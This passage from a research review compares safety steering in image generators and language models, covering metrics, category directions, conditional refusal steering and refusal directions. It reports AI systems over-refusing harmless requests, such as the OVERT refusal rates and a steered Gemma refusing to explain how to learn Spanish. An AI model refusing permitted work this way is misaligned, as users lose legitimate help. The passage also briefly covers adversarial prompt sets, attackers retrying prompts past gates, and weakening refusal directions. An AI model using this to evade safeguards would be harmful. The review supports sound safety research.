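| SafeRedir | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3,000 from COCO | 31.3 → 31.3 | 4.4 | Tan and colleagues |
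| Transferred direction, ridge map | Z-Image-Turbo | 5,000 from LAION | 31.9 → 28.7 | 31.7 → 42.2 | Poppi and colleagues |
| Transferred direction, orthogonal map | Z-Image-Turbo | 5,000 from LAION | 31.9 → 24.9 | 31.7 → 73.5 | Poppi and colleagues |
| Steering Fields | FLUX1 | 1,000 from COCO | 31 → 31 | 34.2 | Facchiano and colleagues |
| Steering Fields | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1,000 from COCO | 32 → 32 | 46.4 | Facchiano and colleagues |
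| SAFREE | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1,000 from COCO | 32 → 32 | 46.0 | Facchiano and colleagues |

FID values from different papers can't be compared. For example, two papers test Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting, on the same generator and with captions from the same collection. Their CLIP scores are nearly the same, but one FID is more than double the other. Much of the gap probably comes from the number of images each paper used, because FID tends to rise as the sample shrinks.

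The reference set for FID also differs. Poppi and colleagues compare generated pictures with the photographs that go with the captions, so even the unsteered generator scores 31.7. Tan and colleagues compare steered pictures with the same generator's unsteered ones, so the unsteered score is zero. Facchiano and colleagues do the same, and Xiang and colleagues probably do too, since they list no FID for the unmodified model. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) uses another set-up and reports an FID of 27.1 for SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 16.6 for the unmodified model.

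An FID measured against the generator's own pictures can rise even when the new pictures are just as good, for example when one giraffe is replaced by a different but equally good one. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, the retraining method ESD had an FID of 38.2 even though it barely changed the unsafe rate or the CLIP score (31.35 compared with 31.43). SAFREE's FID of 43.8 looks less alarming by comparison.

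Comparisons within one paper are more reliable than comparisons across papers. Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting lowers the CLIP score by about two points in both tests. SAFREE lowers it by about one point on the older generator, and SafeRedir barely lowers it. The orthogonal map lowers it by seven points at a steering strength of 3. Poppi and colleagues also tried a strength of 4 on this generator, so the worst FID may be higher than 73.5.

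Neither Steering Fields nor SAFREE appears to do harm by CLIP score on the same generator. Facchiano and colleagues also used VQAScore, the probability that a vision-language model answers yes when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. SAFREE lowered it from 0.92 to 0.90, while Steering Fields left it at 0.92.

### Why giraffes are an easy test

Xiang and colleagues give giraffes in the grass, bananas on a string and a car parked at a house as examples of harmless prompts. A safety method could leave all three images intact and still ruin harmless images that resemble unsafe ones, such as those in a midwifery textbook.

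Suppose the dot product with a direction pointing towards sexual content is −0.5 for a picture of giraffes, 3 for a breastfeeding mother and 4 for a pornographic scene. Clipped projection at k = 1 leaves the giraffes unchanged but moves the breastfeeding picture by 3, three quarters as far as the pornographic one. A test on COCO captions would show no damage. The same problem affects any method that reacts to similarity with unsafe content, because such a method changes unrelated pictures very little.

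Captions from LAION, a large collection of pictures from the web, have the same weakness. Poppi and colleagues used only captions for pictures that LAION tags as "safe". This is a sensible way to keep pornography out of a harmless test set, but it probably also removes many surgical photographs and nude paintings.

Ahn and Jung's method, DES, scores well even though it deliberately protects borderline prompts less. DES retrains the text encoder to move unsafe prompts towards safe ones, with a penalty that keeps harmless prompts where they were. The penalty is weaker for harmless prompts that resemble the word "nudity", which Ahn and Jung describe as ambiguous prompts that can move moderately along with the unsafe ones. On COCO captions, DES improved FID from 16.6 to 15.4.

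They also found that harmless prompts had a positive cosine similarity with the encoding of "nudity", even when they picked the harmless prompts least similar to the unsafe ones. This may be because all encoded prompts share a common component. Whatever the cause, the similarity is a problem for SAFREE, which relies on harmless words having little in common with its encoded unsafe phrases.

### Checking the details of a picture

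CLIP score and FID can also miss errors on ordinary prompts. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that recent safety methods appear to do almost no harm to ordinary images because neither measure checks whether a picture has the right objects, numbers and colors. In one of their examples, a picture without the yellow beak specified in the prompt gets a higher CLIP score than the correct picture.

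They therefore used TIFA, a test that turns each of 4,081 prompts into questions about the picture, 25,829 in total. They generated one picture per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a vision-language model answered the questions. The score is the percentage of answers that match the prompt. In the table, the unsafe rate is an average over five sets of sexual prompts, four of them adversarial. RECE and MACE edit the model's weights, and SAGE is a version of DES that Yousaf and colleagues designed.

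| Method | TIFA | CLIP score | FID | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 67.6% |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.9 | 1.2% |
| RECE | 74.8 | 26.0 | 17.5 | 18.1% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 73.9 | 25.5 | 21.9 | 59.8% |
| DES | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.2 | 1.0% |
| MACE | 62.6 | 23.8 | 24.9 | 7.4% |

DES supports their case best because it has a better FID than the unmodified model, but its share of correct answers is 4.7 points lower. Its score falls from 84.1 to 71.1 on questions about food, but only from 52.9 to 51.7 on questions about where things are.

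The criticism is stronger for FID than for the CLIP score. FID puts DES well ahead of Safe Latent Diffusion, while TIFA puts it behind. The CLIP score ranks all ten models in the full comparison in the same order as TIFA, except that it ties DES with Safe Latent Diffusion. Its main fault is that it makes losses look small. Both models lost one CLIP point, but Safe Latent Diffusion lost 2.4 TIFA points and DES lost 4.7.

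Safe Latent Diffusion is the only steering method in the comparison, and it steers away from all categories at once. Its TIFA score looks respectable partly because the medium setting did so little, leaving 59.8% of images unsafe. Even so, its success rate on another test, GenEval, fell from 34.9% to 25.8% for pictures of two objects. The maximum setting would probably do more harm, since it lowered the CLIP score by two points in tests by Tan and colleagues.

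Yousaf and colleagues explain the losses by what they call semantic collapse, in which retraining the text encoder pushes different prompts closer together. They rescale each encoded prompt to length 1 and measure the spread:

spread = average of ‖encoded prompt − average encoded prompt‖²

DES reduced the spread to 80% of its original value, and to 68% for food prompts. Across the 11 kinds of question, accuracy fell more where the spread shrank more (r = −0.86). SAGE differs from DES only in adding penalties for shrinking the spread and for changing which prompts lie near each other, so its success is stronger evidence than the correlation that collapse explains the loss of accuracy. Collapse can't explain every loss, though, because Safe Latent Diffusion's TIFA score also fell, and that method doesn't alter the text encoder.

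A steering vector could have a similar effect. Adding the same vector to every encoded prompt leaves the distances between them unchanged, but rescaling the results to length 1 can shrink those distances. For example, two prompts encoded as (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a spread of 0.5. Adding (3, 3) moves them to (4, 3) and (3, 4). Rescaling then gives (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a spread of only 0.02. The effect on pictures would depend on whether the generator rescales its encoded prompts before using them. Yousaf and colleagues didn't test any vectors of this kind.

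TIFA's prompts are ordinary, so a good score doesn't establish that a method spares borderline ones.

### Prompts that image services refuse

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky. One prompt is for a tutorial on setting off fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the game Minecraft. DALL-E 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro refused it, while Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated an image.

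A language model wrote the prompts, mostly by adapting harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse, and then removed any that seemed harmful. Cheng and colleagues had people check 100 prompts per category, and in every category more than 92% of those that had passed this filter were harmless. The researchers also kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, refused often enough. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that each service refused in a sample of 200 per category, or 100 for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT.

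| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3, API | DALL-E 3, ChatGPT | FLUX1.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (individuals) | 36.0 | 7.5 | 88.0 | 14.5 |
| Privacy (organizations) | 17.5 | 22.0 | 91.0 | 3.0 |
| Copyright | 9.5 | 5.5 | 47.0 | 3.0 |
| Discrimination | 13.0 | 11.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 |
| Self-harm | 18.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 |
| Sexual content | 68.0 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 62.0 |
| Illegal activities | 48.0 | 42.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 |
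| Unethical or unsafe actions | 19.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 12.5 |
| Violence | 32.5 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 86.5 |
| Average | 29.1 | 18.5 | 51.7 | 35.9 |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an external safety checker refused only 2% of the harmless prompts. Ordinary users would meet far fewer refusals than these benchmark rates, because the benchmark selects prompts that provoke them. The services tested are also old as of December 2026. The differences between categories are still informative. FLUX1.1 Pro refused 86.5% of the harmless violence prompts but only 3% of the copyright ones, so an operator would learn little from a single average.

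Some refusals had little to do with whether the prompt was harmful. In the illegal activities category, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts but only 58.4% of their harmful counterparts. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a refused prompt for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes and an accepted prompt for a realistic scene of smugglers charting similar routes in a warehouse.

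They report a strong correlation (0.898) between refusing harmless prompts and responding safely to harmful ones, and call this a fundamental trade-off. The trade-off isn't strict, since in their averages DALL-E 3 through the API refused about half as many harmless prompts as FLUX1.1 Pro but responded safely to harmful ones more often (67.4% compared with 62.2%).

Cheng and colleagues left out methods that guide generation or retrain the model because, they said, these usually address isolated problems. Steering would have needed a different measure anyway, because OVERT counts a response as a refusal only if there is no picture or the picture is completely masked. A method that put clothes on every patient in a medical prompt would have a refusal rate of zero.

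Their experiment with rewriting prompts is closer to steering, because rewriting also returns an altered picture instead of a refusal. Refusal rates alone overstate how well rewriting works, because many of the new prompts lose their original meaning. For sexual content, rewriting reduced refusals by DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT from 36.5% to 7%, but human raters found that only 66.2% of the new prompts kept the original meaning. For illegal activities, refusals fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the prompts kept their meaning.

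A test for steering could take OVERT's prompts and ask TIFA-style questions about the sensitive detail, such as whether the wound is visible. An operator can also adapt the prompts to its own policy. Cheng and colleagues showed this by changing one instruction so that the copyright prompts involved only works by dead authors. A medical site could similarly generate prompts for a policy that allows nudity.

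### Borderline requests

The table lists some requests that many operators would want to allow, and the category directions most likely to interfere with them. These are predictions based on how the directions work. The actual effect would depend on the prompt pairs and the steering strength.

| Request | Directions likely to act | What the picture might lose |
|---|---|---|
| A mother breastfeeding, for a health leaflet | Sexual content | The bare breast, and with it the latch that the leaflet explains |
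| A deep burn, for a nursing course | Violence, self-harm | The damaged tissue that students have to recognize |
| A reclining nude in the style of Titian | Sexual content | The nudity |
| A street after an air strike, for a news site | Violence, shocking images | The dead and injured |
| A swastika on a Hindu temple, for a religion textbook | Hate | The symbol, or its correct shape |
| A Nazi rally, for a history lesson | Hate | The flags and armbands |

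Better prompt pairs might help with some of these requests. If some of the safe prompts describe breastfeeding and anatomy lessons, bare skin appears in both the safe and unsafe prompts, and much of it cancels out of the average difference. The resulting direction should depend more on sexual acts and poses, but it will suppress plain nudity less. The same approach could work for the temple, whose swastika usually differs from the Nazi one in its colors and surroundings.

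A safety direction can't separate a harmless request from a harmful one if both produce the same picture. A picture of a Nazi rally for a history lesson may look exactly like one a neo-Nazi group would use as propaganda, and a picture of air strike victims could appear on a news site or on a site that glorifies killing. The operator has to decide, based on the site's purpose, whether to steer away from that category at all, or use a gate that depends on who is asking and why.

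A method can get a worse safety score for handling harmless requests correctly. NudeNet flags exposed breasts whether or not a baby is feeding, so a method that preserves breastfeeding pictures gets a higher unsafe rate than one that covers the breasts.

OVERT covers only part of this ground. Its definition of harmful sexual content excludes sex education and wellness, so the high refusal rates in that category suggest that health sites may see harmless requests refused. Its discrimination category is less relevant to teaching about hate. Cheng and colleagues wanted more concrete scenes in that category, and their example is a Buddhist monk who tries to walk through a brick wall and leaves a chalk outline of his body. A service that accepts this prompt might still refuse to draw a rally for a lesson about hate.

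### Steering every prompt or only flagged ones

DTVI steers every prompt, so its protection doesn't depend on a gate. Tan and colleagues argue that gates are likely to miss new kinds of attack. SafeRedir steers only the prompts its gate flags, and it degrades pictures much less on harmless captions, with a CLIP score of 31.31 and an FID of 4.43, compared with 30.66 and 20.54 for DTVI. Tan and colleagues also used LPIPS to measure how different steered and unsteered pictures look, and report 0.43 for DTVI and 0.10 for SafeRedir.

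Suppose a service gets 100,000 requests, 500 of them unsafe. Steering every request alters 99,500 harmless pictures, most of them slightly. A gate that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts alters only 995, but if it also misses 5% of the unsafe ones, 25 unsafe requests get no protection. The gate seems the better choice for users who come across nudity by accident. It is a weaker choice against attackers, who can keep trying until they find a prompt it misses and then share that prompt.

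The measured results only partly support the fear of new attacks. The table gives defense success rates, where higher is better.

| Sexual prompts | DTVI | SafeRedir |
|---|---|---|
| I2P, written by real users | 94.7% | 79.1% |
| SneakyPrompt, adversarial | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| MMA-Diffusion, adversarial | 97.5% | 88.3% |
| P4D, adversarial | 86.7% | 93.0% |

SafeRedir did worst on I2P, the set of prompts from real users, and beat DTVI on one of the adversarial sets. Missed detections may well explain the I2P result, though Tan and colleagues don't report how often SafeRedir's gate opened. They tested SafeRedir as a competitor to their own method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

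The second stage of DTVI offers a middle course, because its clipped projection acts only where an activation already points towards unsafe content. Used alone, this stage prevented more unsafe images than the prompt stage alone, and its FID on harmless captions was 12.7, compared with 19.3 for the prompt stage. Using both stages gave the best protection but raised FID to 20.5. Clipping therefore gives some of the benefit of a gate without relying on a single decision that can fail completely. Tan and colleagues suggest adjusting the strength to each prompt as future work.

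Neither approach solves the problem of borderline prompts. SafeRedir's excellent scores mean that its gate rarely does much to everyday captions. A prompt for a surgical photograph is much more likely to open the gate, and the picture then gets the full correction. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), which also uses a gate, notes that a low threshold catches more unsafe prompts but needlessly changes more harmless ones. In its tests on two sets of adversarial prompts, the gate flagged about 99% at every threshold. The threshold therefore matters mainly for prompts that are harder to classify, which everyday captions don't include. Papers on gated methods should report how often the gate opens for borderline prompts in each category.

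### Whether category directions over-block less

Category directions seem clearly useful when an operator permits a whole category of content. For example, a museum that blocks only hate can leave out the direction that removes nudity, whereas a global direction would also remove nudity from images of a Venus. The benefit depends on leakage, which here is how much the hate direction also suppresses nudity.

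Within a blocked category, a category-specific direction may over-block more than a global one. In keyword tests by Xiang and colleagues, steering away from all seven categories at once suppressed sexual content much less than steering away from sexual content alone. The global direction lets more pornography through, but it probably also leaves more oil paintings intact. An operator who switches from a global direction to a sexual-content direction should lower the steering strength before judging the effect on art or medicine.

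There is little evidence from harmless captions, and it is mixed. Poppi and colleagues found an advantage for directions chosen by true labels, which would presumably let an operator steer less strongly and damage fewer pictures. But they measured CLIP scores on only 300 safe captions, all of them ordinary.

Choosing one category at a time made almost no difference to images from harmless requests in tests by Xiang and colleagues. With CASG, Safe Latent Diffusion's CLIP score on COCO captions rose from 29.2 to 29.4 and its FID stayed at about 52. SAFREE got slightly worse on both measures, and again in a repeat test with stronger prompt guidance. This isn't surprising, because CASG selects an unsafe category even when the request is harmless, such as one for a picture of bananas.

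Yousaf and colleagues provide indirect evidence that suppressing fewer categories does less harm to the results of harmless requests. SAGE had a CLIP score of 26.4 when they trained it on sexual content alone, and 24.9 when they also trained it on violence and illegal activity. The unmodified models both scored 26.5. The score for DES also fell, from 25.5 to 24.7. These methods retrain the text encoder, and the two versions used slightly different generators, so the result may not carry over to steering vectors.

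None of these comparisons used borderline prompts. A fair test would first adjust the global direction and the category direction until they suppress the blocked category equally well. It would then compare them on harmless prompts, both borderline ones from the blocked category, such as classical nudes when sexual content is blocked, and sensitive ones from permitted categories, such as war photographs. If the category direction is selective, it should preserve the war photographs clearly better than the global direction does, but there is little reason to expect it to preserve the nudes any better.

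## The same method in language models

An image generator almost always returns a picture, but a language model can refuse an unsafe request, give a safe answer on the same topic, or comply. If a user asks for insults aimed at someone pale, the model might decline, suggest something kind to say, or list the insults. An operator therefore has to decide whether to steer the model towards refusals or safe answers.

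The timing also differs, because a language model writes one token at a time and runs through all its layers for each one. Steering usually adds the vector in every run, and each steered token becomes part of the input for the next, so a small effect can build up over a long answer.

### A steering vector for each category

In *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models*, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) computed a separate steering vector for each kind of harm in a language model. As in image generators, each vector was the average difference in activations between safe and unsafe texts. They took these activations from the attention layers.

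The researchers took their unsafe texts from two datasets, CatQA and BeaverTails. CatQA has 50 harmful questions in each of 11 categories, and GPT-4 rewrote each question into a harmless one with as few changes as possible. For example, a question about committing medical billing fraud became one about preventing it. BeaverTails is much larger and has 14 categories of harm and a general "safe" category. The researchers tested three categories from each dataset.

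They also tried two ways of filtering the examples. One of them, pruning, keeps only the half of the pairs whose activations differ most, on the theory that a small difference means the model's activations barely reflect the harm. Pruning lowered the unsafe rate in all three CatQA categories, often without making the text worse. It could also favor badly matched pairs, since two questions that differ in many ways will have very different activations.

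The second filter, called guided extraction, has the model answer each prompt and GPT-4 judge the answer. It then sorts the activations by whether the answer was unsafe, so a harmful question that the model refused to answer counts as a safe example.

The table gives unsafe rates on CatQA, as judged by GPT-4, for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The safe examples were either the rewritten questions or generic instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

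| Model and category | No steering | Rewritten questions | Generic instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, adult content | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Llama 2, hate, harassment and violence | 80% | 65% | 0% |
| Llama 2, physical harm | 80% | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3, adult content | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3, hate, harassment and violence | 92.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3, physical harm | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros are less impressive because the text also became less coherent. With the rewritten questions, Llama 3's coherence, which a separate model scored from 0 to 4, fell by about one point in every category. With generic instructions, three of the four published examples from Llama 2 consist mostly of repeated words such as "the" and "and". Such text contains no harmful content for GPT-4 to detect, just as a ruined image contains no body parts for NudeNet to detect.

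The quality scores didn't reliably detect this damage. In the two categories where Llama 2's unsafe rate fell to zero, its average helpfulness score rose slightly, although all three garbled examples come from those categories. The scores also vary for reasons other than steering. Llama 3's unsteered helpfulness on adult content is 0.54 in one table and 0.87 in another, a bigger difference than steering made in either table.

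The test set was small too. A rate of 92.5% suggests 40 test questions, and CatQA has only 50 per category. Either the vectors came from about ten questions, or some questions were used both to produce the vectors and to test them.

The BeaverTails results are more reliable because they use 1,500 examples per category to compute the vectors and 150 to 200 separate prompts to test them. The next table gives the results for Llama 3.

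| Category | Unsafe, no steering | Unsafe, plain average | Unsafe, guided | Coherence, plain average | Coherence, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | 80.1% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 2.44 → 1.95 | 2.40 → 2.38 |
| Terrorism and organized crime | 85.3% | 3.3% | 7.3% | 2.53 → 1.99 | 2.49 → 2.66 |
| Hate speech | 61.3% | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.34 → 2.01 | 2.29 → 2.39 |

Guided vectors left slightly more unsafe answers but kept the text about as coherent as before. This is the best evidence in the paper that category vectors can work. The result didn't hold for Llama 2, where the guided vectors left 33% to 68% of answers unsafe and the plain average left 32% to 58%.

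### SafeSteer

Mostly the same team developed the method further in *SafeSteer*, where they criticize the 2024 work for lacking comparisons with other methods and for reducing quality to achieve safety. The published version, *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering* (Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), aims for safe answers instead of refusals. One of its motivating examples is a crime-game character who must be able to talk about crime and stay in character while avoiding other kinds of content.

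The method contrasts unsafe examples from one category with generic safe ones, so it needs no matched pairs. It takes its vectors from Llama 2 7B Chat, a version with extensive safety training. The paper's CatQA results are the same as those from 2024, including the zeros, so the new evidence comes from BeaverTails.

The next table compares SafeSteer with two earlier steering methods on the chat model. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) computes its vector from multiple-choice questions, and spectral editing of activations (SEA) uses projections. Helpfulness is again scored from 0 to 4.

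| Category | Unsafe: CAA | Unsafe: SEA | Unsafe: SafeSteer | Helpfulness: no steering | Helpfulness: CAA | Helpfulness: SEA | Helpfulness: SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | 31.3% | 14% | 7.3% | 3.10 | 1.91 | 2.71 | 3.16 |
| Hate speech | 2% | 9.5% | 2% | 3.29 | 1.96 | 2.77 | 3.46 |
| Terrorism and organized crime | 14% | 20.8% | 2.7% | 3.30 | 1.88 | 2.76 | 3.03 |

SafeSteer did best on helpfulness among the three methods and at least as well as the others on safety. Compared with no steering, it lowered helpfulness on terrorism prompts by 0.27, which is too much to attribute to chance with 150 prompts. It raised helpfulness in the other two categories by smaller amounts.

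The paper gives no unsafe rate for the chat model without steering, so it is unclear how much safer SafeSteer made it. Ghosh and colleagues say that safety was not a major concern for that model to begin with. They also label the safety results with a strength of −0.5 and the helpfulness results with 0.5, without explaining the change of sign, so the two sets of results may not describe the same setting.

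The useful range of strengths seems narrow. For the child abuse category, Ghosh and colleagues report that helpfulness drops sharply above a strength of 1.0, only twice the value they used in the main comparison.

Ghosh and colleagues also report no refusal rates, so the evidence that SafeSteer avoids refusals consists of examples. Some are good. Asked for the easiest way to win a fight, the unsteered model first suggests killing the opponent, while the steered model recommends fighting fair and staying calm. Other steered answers are safe but wrong. One, carried over from the 2024 paper, defines hate speech as speech that doesn't discriminate against anyone. Another example casts doubt on the SafeSteer paper's claim that when steering fails, the answer is still less harmful than it would have been without steering. Asked for jokes about Mexicans, the unsteered model makes one about poverty,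 and the steered model lists several stereotypes about immigration and crime.

They tested each vector only on its own category. A hate vector that also stopped the game character from discussing a bank robbery would have scored just as well, so the results don't show that the vectors are selective.

### Conditional activation steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, separate two jobs that a category direction normally does at once. A condition vector detects the category, and a behavior vector makes the model refuse. The behavior vector is the same for every category:

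new h = h + gate × α × v

Here v is the refusal vector, and the gate is 1 if the prompt matches the condition and 0 otherwise. To check for a match, the method projects the activation h onto the condition vector c and calculates the cosine similarity between h and its projection. If h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate opens. For an activation of (1, 4), the similarity is only 0.24 and the gate stays closed. (In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a squashing function to the projection.)

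An automatic search chooses the layer, the threshold, and whether the gate opens above or below it. The model checks the condition only once, while it processes the prompt. If the gate opens, the model adds the refusal vector for every token of the answer. The check therefore can't detect an answer that turns harmful halfway through.

To find the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers. Both kinds of opening are paired with the same instructions, so the topic should largely cancel out. Lee and colleagues then took the direction along which the activations varied most, instead of the average difference between refusals and compliant answers.

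They first tested a single condition for harmful prompts in general. In the table, the figure before the slash is the percentage of 450 harmful prompts that each model refused, and the figure after it is the percentage of 500 harmless prompts refused.

| Model | No steering | Always steered | Steered only when the gate opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
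| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 |

Without the gate, steering made most of the models nearly useless. With the gate, they refused many more harmful prompts and few more harmless ones. But the harmless prompts were easy, such as naming two countries that use the euro, and came from the same dataset as the harmless examples used to build the condition vector. Like giraffes in the image tests, they are a weak test of how the method handles borderline requests.

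Lee and colleagues then built separate conditions for hate speech, sexual content, crime planning, legal opinions and health consultations. They rewrote the same harmless instructions to fit each category, and contrasted each category with the other four and with the original instructions. This contrast should prevent a condition from responding to harm in general.

They switched on refusal for one category at a time and measured refusals on all six kinds of prompt. This is close to a test that image research lacks, in which researchers suppress each category in turn and measure the effect on every category. Refusals are also much easier to recognize than traces of hate in a picture. They report, using pie charts, that refusals rose selectively for the chosen category. However, a language model wrote each prompt to fit one category, so prompts that mix categories could be harder.

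In principle, the conditions also combine well. An operator can have the model refuse prompts that match either hate speech or legal opinions, with a separate threshold for each. Both conditions trigger the same refusal vector, so the directions can't dilute or cancel each other as they can in image generators. Rules that added refusals in some categories while relaxing them in others worked less reliably.

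Reversing a condition makes the model refuse everything except one category, which might suit a health assistant. This also worked on four kinds of prompt, including gambling and financial advice, that the researchers had not used to build the conditions. It worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, probably because hate speech differs more from the other categories in meaning.

The refusal vector is not specific to any category, so the selectivity here comes from the gate. This suits an operator who is content with refusals, but it is less useful to one who wants a model to discuss a violent event without the gore, because a refusal blocks the whole answer.

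### One refusal direction or several

The success of a shared refusal vector fits a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues. According to the summary in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, and strengthening it makes the model refuse harmless ones too. If this fully explains refusal, "hate refusal" and "violence refusal" would be the same direction.

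In 2025, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues reported several independent refusal directions, as well as "concept cones", which contain all the positive mixtures of a few basic directions. They also warned that two directions at right angles can still affect each other during steering, because later layers may combine them.

Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and those for safety and content policy were more alike than the rest.

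Similarities of that size are hard to interpret. Ten of the 11 directions have the same harmless prompts as their reference point, which makes them look alike even when their categories have nothing in common. Suppose hateful prompts average (1, 0, 0), criminal ones (0, 1, 0) and harmless ones (0, 0, 1). The differences from the harmless average are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), and their cosine similarity is 0.5.

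Joad and colleagues found that steering with any of the directions increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. They conclude that the directions differ mainly in how the model refuses, since some produce moral judgments, others legal warnings, and others a terse "I don't understand".

At the strengths in Joad and colleagues' main table, the hate speech and crime directions each made Gemma refuse all 100 harmful prompts and all 100 harmless ones. Any two directions look the same once the model refuses everything. They also tried weaker settings and found the same overall trade-off, which is better evidence that the directions have the same effect. But they pooled the harmful prompts, so the test can't show whether a weak hate speech direction makes the model refuse hateful requests before violent ones.

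Their analysis with sparse autoencoders offers an explanation. A small group of features was active across all kinds of refusal, while many others were active in only one or a few. Steering along any of the directions would strengthen the shared features, and the other features would affect the wording. Results were more mixed in experiments that weakened refusals. Directions for single kinds of refusal often had little effect on the other kinds, while a direction computed from all 11 kinds had a broad effect.

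Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found a similar effect on wording. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model's own instructions, which Gemma 2 9B also refuses to answer. The directions for the two kinds of request were about 75 degrees apart. When they added the harmful-request direction to questions about the model's instructions, the model still usually refused, but words such as "harmful" and "illegal" became four times as common. Random vectors of the same size had no such effect.

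Suppressing the features linked to one kind of refusal weakened mainly that kind. This is the clearest sign of separate mechanisms in these studies, but it rests on 10 to 20 prompts per category. The categories also include questions about a model's instructions, which differ from harmful requests much more than violence differs from hate.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that one direction was enough to control refusals that came from safety training, but even five dimensions didn't reliably control refusals in more general contexts. This helps reconcile the two views, because refusal as a whole may need several directions even if refusals of hate, violence and crime mostly share one.

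A "refusal direction" found by contrasting refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones captures topic and harm as well as refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a method for replacing flat refusals with constructive alternatives, instead contrasts harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers. Because both sets are harmful, much of the harm cancels out, and the resulting direction isolates refusal better.

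Current evidence suggests that models represent different kinds of harm separately but use a largely shared mechanism to refuse them. Conditional steering takes advantage of both properties. An operator who instead computes a separate refusal vector for each category will probably get vectors that all have nearly the same effect.

### Over-refusal by category

A shared refusal mechanism makes it hard to confine over-refusal, the text equivalent of over-blocking, to one category. The hate speech direction tested by Joad and colleagues is an extreme case, although they don't break down their results for harmless prompts by topic.

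Khindkar and Povarova saw the same problem with milder steering. Strengthening the features linked to harmful requests made Gemma refuse 8 of 50 ordinary questions, while strengthening random features caused no refusals in 150 attempts. In one case, Gemma refused to explain how to learn Spanish, saying that learning a language is "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

Training seems to allow finer control. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes a model that learns to begin each refusal with a marker for the category of refusal, so that an operator can set how readily the model uses each marker. Adjusting the markers separately changed refusals category by category. When the model had one marker for all refusals, lowering the threshold raised refusals in every category and doubled the refusal rate on contrast prompts, which are acceptable requests that resemble ones the model should refuse.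 However, safety was a single category among the five, and the others covered problems such as incomplete questions, so the result doesn't establish that the method could control refusals for hate and violence separately.

Khindkar and Povarova cite a 2026 study by Alagharu and colleagues that combines this kind of training with steering. Alagharu's team trained a model with category markers, then obtained separate directions for different kinds of refusal and used them to control several categories. An operator who can retrain a model may therefore be able to give it more selective refusal directions than it had before.
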